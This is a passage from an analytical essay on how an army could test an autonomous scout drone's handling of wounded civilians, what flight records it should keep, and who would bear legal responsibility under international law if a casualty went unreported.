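These settings give 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations, and flying each one ten times would take 1,440 flights. Engineers can reduce the number by testing the detector and the decision software separately. Visibility mainly affects whether the detector raises an alarm, so they can test its effect by flying the detector over child-sized manikins. After a solver has searched the rules for conflicts, they can feed artificial alarms to the decision software in a simulator for the 36 combinations of the other settings. They still need some flights with the complete system, because the detector and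 software may not work correctly when combined.

The army needs people to test the order's wording. It could give the same written order to three engineers, have each program a drone without consulting the others, and compare how the drones behave. If one drone reports at 14:20 and another waits until it lands, the order is unclear about when to report, and the commander needs to rewrite it.

Four measurements matter most:

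- **Missed casualties:** the share of wounded people the drone films but does not flag.
- **False reports:** the share of reports for which there was no wounded person.
- **Needless breaches of silence:** transmissions that the order did not allow or that a false alarm caused.
- **Time to report:** the time from the child's first appearance on camera until someone who can send medics has the position.

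The last measurement has to continue after landing, because a marked recording can't help anyone until someone opens it. The trial should therefore include the staff who would handle the recording. They should work under the real secrecy rule and not know which flights include a casualty.

The army should judge the four results together, because a drone can do well on some while doing badly on others. A drone that never transmits makes no false reports by radio and never breaks silence, and one that transmits at every motionless shape misses very few people. The army should also set the pass marks before the trial, when nobody has a result to defend.

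Tests with staged casualties need a separate result for each trick. An enemy will repeat whichever trick works best, so if the drone resists nine tricks out of ten, its failure on the tenth matters far more than its average result.

### Why rare failures need many trials

Suppose the drone completes 300 independent runs without needlessly breaking silence. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The army can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but the trial doesn't support a stronger claim. At a 1% rate, a fleet flying 1,000 similar missions would break silence needlessly about ten times.

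As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n independent runs supports a failure rate below about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% |
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% |

A single failure makes the task harder. To support the same 1% claim with one failure, the army would need 473 runs.

Common failures are easier to measure than rare ones. A detector that misses 10% of wounded people would miss about 30 in 300 trials, and the army could then estimate that the true rate is between roughly 7% and 14%.

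The runs must also be independent. If engineers simulate the same ten scenes 30 times each, and the software always responds to a scene the same way, they have only ten independent results. Ten results without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%.

Testing the drone through field use would take too long. If a scout drone meets a wounded civilian on one flight in 50, the army would need 15,000 flights to collect 300 encounters, and every failure would harm real people.

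Short trials can miss faults that develop slowly. In February 1991, a software fault stopped a US Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia from intercepting a missile that killed 28 Americans (Gaeta, 2024, *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*). The battery's timing error grew the longer it ran. Armies that leave scout drones switched on for days should test them for that long.

A substantial update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Three hundred runs without a failure using the old detector do not show how often the new one fails.

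### What the drone must record

If the child dies, an investigator will need to reconstruct what information the drone had and why it stayed silent. The record should include:

- the software version, the mission order and the instructions for casualties, with the names of the people who approved them;
- the full footage, with the time, the drone's position and the detector's scores;
- every message the drone received, including any about the patrol's safety;
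- the rule the drone applied, the rules that rule defeated and any fallback duty;
- who opened the recording at base, when they did so and whom they told.

The drone has to keep the full footage, because a list of alarms would omit a child the detector missed. An hour of video at 8 megabits per second takes up 3.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Engineers should be able to run the same software on the recorded data and get the same decision, so the drone must also record any random numbers the software uses.

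The same record could reveal where the patrol was hiding, how long scouts stay silent and how much their cameras can see. Encryption reduces the danger if the enemy captures the drone. The drone can encrypt each part of the record with a key that cannot decrypt it, while the decryption key stays at base.

After the drone lands, secrecy may keep its record from the medics, the investigator and the family. The army can avoid some of this by having the drone write two files. The first would contain the child's position, the time and a picture, and the medics would get it immediately. The second would contain the mission details, and only an investigator with security clearance would see it. The army could also give an outside body a digital fingerprint of both files, a short code that no longer matches if anybody edits them. The fingerprint would not reveal the files' contents.

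The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, wants states to be open about the AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause. It also says people have a right to refuse the use of their personal data in such systems. These demands conflict if the army films a child who cannot consent, because deleting the footage would protect the child's privacy but also destroy the evidence. Keeping the footage in the restricted file is probably the best compromise.

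### Who answers if the child dies unreported

A state can be responsible for the child's death even if nobody is guilty of a crime. The state is responsible if conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it may then owe compensation. A person is guilty only if they committed a defined crime with the required state of mind.

Under Article 91 of Protocol I, a party to the conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility also cover omissions by a state's organs, including its army, and conduct that exceeds their authority. If the operator ignores the commander's instructions about casualties, the state is still responsible for the result.

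The absence of a crew does not remove the duty either. Gaeta points out that some peacetime rules on rescue at sea address the ship's master, so lawyers debate whether they apply to a ship with no master on board. But the rules on attack and the customary duty to search for the wounded bind the parties to the conflict directly, so the same doubt does not arise when a party uses a drone.

Which individuals answer depends on why nobody reported the child in time:

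| Cause | The state | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger justified the silence, and the base told the medics on landing | No breach | None |
| The commander ordered silence without considering casualties, and an early report was feasible | Responsible | The commander |
| The operator loaded an outdated table, which prevented a feasible report | Responsible | The operator, and anyone who should have checked |
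| The detector missed the child despite careful testing | Depends on what more the army could feasibly have done | Probably none |
| The manufacturer hid a known fault | Possibly responsible, especially if it skipped its own tests | The manufacturer's staff, under national law |
| Staff at base left the recording unopened | Responsible | The staff, and possibly their commander |

Most of these people would answer for the drone's actions through military discipline or a civil claim. Designers are especially unlikely to face a war crimes trial, because a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict and they usually work in peacetime. Gaeta cites the legal scholar Marta Bo, who disagrees. Bo argues that programmers might be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime, because their choices continue to control the weapon after its release.

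### Why an omission is harder to prosecute

Under the Rome Statute, a person can commit the crime of directing an attack against civilians even if nobody dies. Gaeta argues that whoever launches an attack with an autonomous weapon performs the criminal act, even if a malfunction sends the weapon to the wrong target. The dispute is then mainly about what that person intended or knew.

When a drone stays silent, a prosecutor has no comparable act to cite and no separate war crime to charge. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Article 86 of Protocol I still requires states to suppress breaches that result from a failure to act, though in practice much of that work falls to national law and military discipline.

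Proving knowledge is another obstacle, since nobody had seen the child when the drone failed to report the casualty. A claim of ignorance would be less convincing after repeated failures. Gaeta suggests that someone who attacks with a weapon that has already hit unintended targets might have the necessary intent. Similarly, a commander who had seen three recordings of unreported casualties and changed nothing could hardly claim that a fourth such failure was unforeseeable.

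If the charge is causing the child's death, the prosecutor must also show that an earlier report would have saved the child. In the example, the child's chance of survival is 0.3 under A and 0.6 under B. Assume that every child who would survive the longer wait would also survive the shorter one. Out of 100 children, 70 die under A, and an immediate message would have saved 30 of them. The probability that an immediate message would have saved a child who died under A is therefore 30 ÷ 70, or about 43%, far below proof beyond reasonable doubt.

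The state's breach does not depend on that calculation. A party that withheld a feasible report failed to take a possible measure, even if the child survived. Compensation for a death would still require a link between the delay and the death. Gaeta notes that the International Law Commission left causation out of its rules on attributing conduct to states, partly because causation is hard to establish for omissions.

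The army would hold much of the evidence. An outsider cannot judge whether the silence was justified without knowing how much danger the patrol was in.

### Whether autonomy leaves a gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Such machines learn by interacting with their surroundings, so they will make mistakes that their makers and users cannot predict. As Gaeta describes the argument, society must either accept harm for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines and their benefits.

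Robert Sparrow, one of the three researchers on naval rescue, applied a similar argument to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes. He argued that the programmer cannot control what a truly autonomous machine later chooses, that it would be unfair to blame the commander for that choice, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

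The argument is weaker for the scout than for the machines Sparrow had in mind. A drone that follows a commander's table makes few choices of its own, and its detector is the main source of unpredictable errors. An army can measure how often the detector misses children, even though nobody can predict which ones it will miss. Whoever accepts that rate can answer for the decision. This reply is less convincing if the drone keeps learning during use, because the measured rate may no longer apply.

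Under civilian law, a user can be convicted over an accident even if a machine played a part in it. Gaeta describes the conviction of a Tesla driver whose car killed two people near Los Angeles in 2019 while its driver-assistance system was steering. The driver was supposed to stay alert and take over if necessary. The scout's operator has no picture to watch, so it would be fairer to look first at the responsibility of the people who decided that the drone would fly unsupervised.

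Legal scholars have also recently asked whether a state can escape responsibility for what its machines do. In a 2023 study that Gaeta criticises, Bérénice Boutin argued that a breach can be attributed to a state only if there is a causal link between it and human conduct. She found that link where an operator controls the system, can override it or acts on its advice, but thought it too weak where nobody can intervene. She proposed treating systems of that last kind as if they were acting under the state's direction and control.

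Gaeta replies that if the decision to deploy a system is enough of a link in some of these cases, it should be enough in all of them. More fundamentally, she argues that attribution does not depend on causation. A state is responsible because the people who deployed the machine were carrying out the state's functions, and the machine is only their tool. Her reply is convincing, and it is even stronger in the case of the wounded child. The breach there would be the state's own failure to take a feasible measure, so nobody would need to establish that the drone had acted at all.

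State responsibility does not fully answer Sparrow, who wanted a person to bear the blame, but sometimes nobody deserves it. If the army tested the drone thoroughly, the commander wrote sensible instructions, and the detector still missed a child under a blanket, the death may be an accident, as it could be if a careful human lookout had missed the child.

A more troubling case arises when many people each neglect a small part of the work. The designer assumes that the commander will consider casualties, the commander assumes that the reviewer did, and the reviewer looked only at attacks. Gaeta asks whether Article 36 could be treated as a duty of the individuals who develop and acquire weapons, so that serious neglect could be a crime, but she leaves the question open. An army can take the simpler step now of requiring one named officer to sign for the drone's measured miss rate and for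 what it will do when it finds a wounded person.
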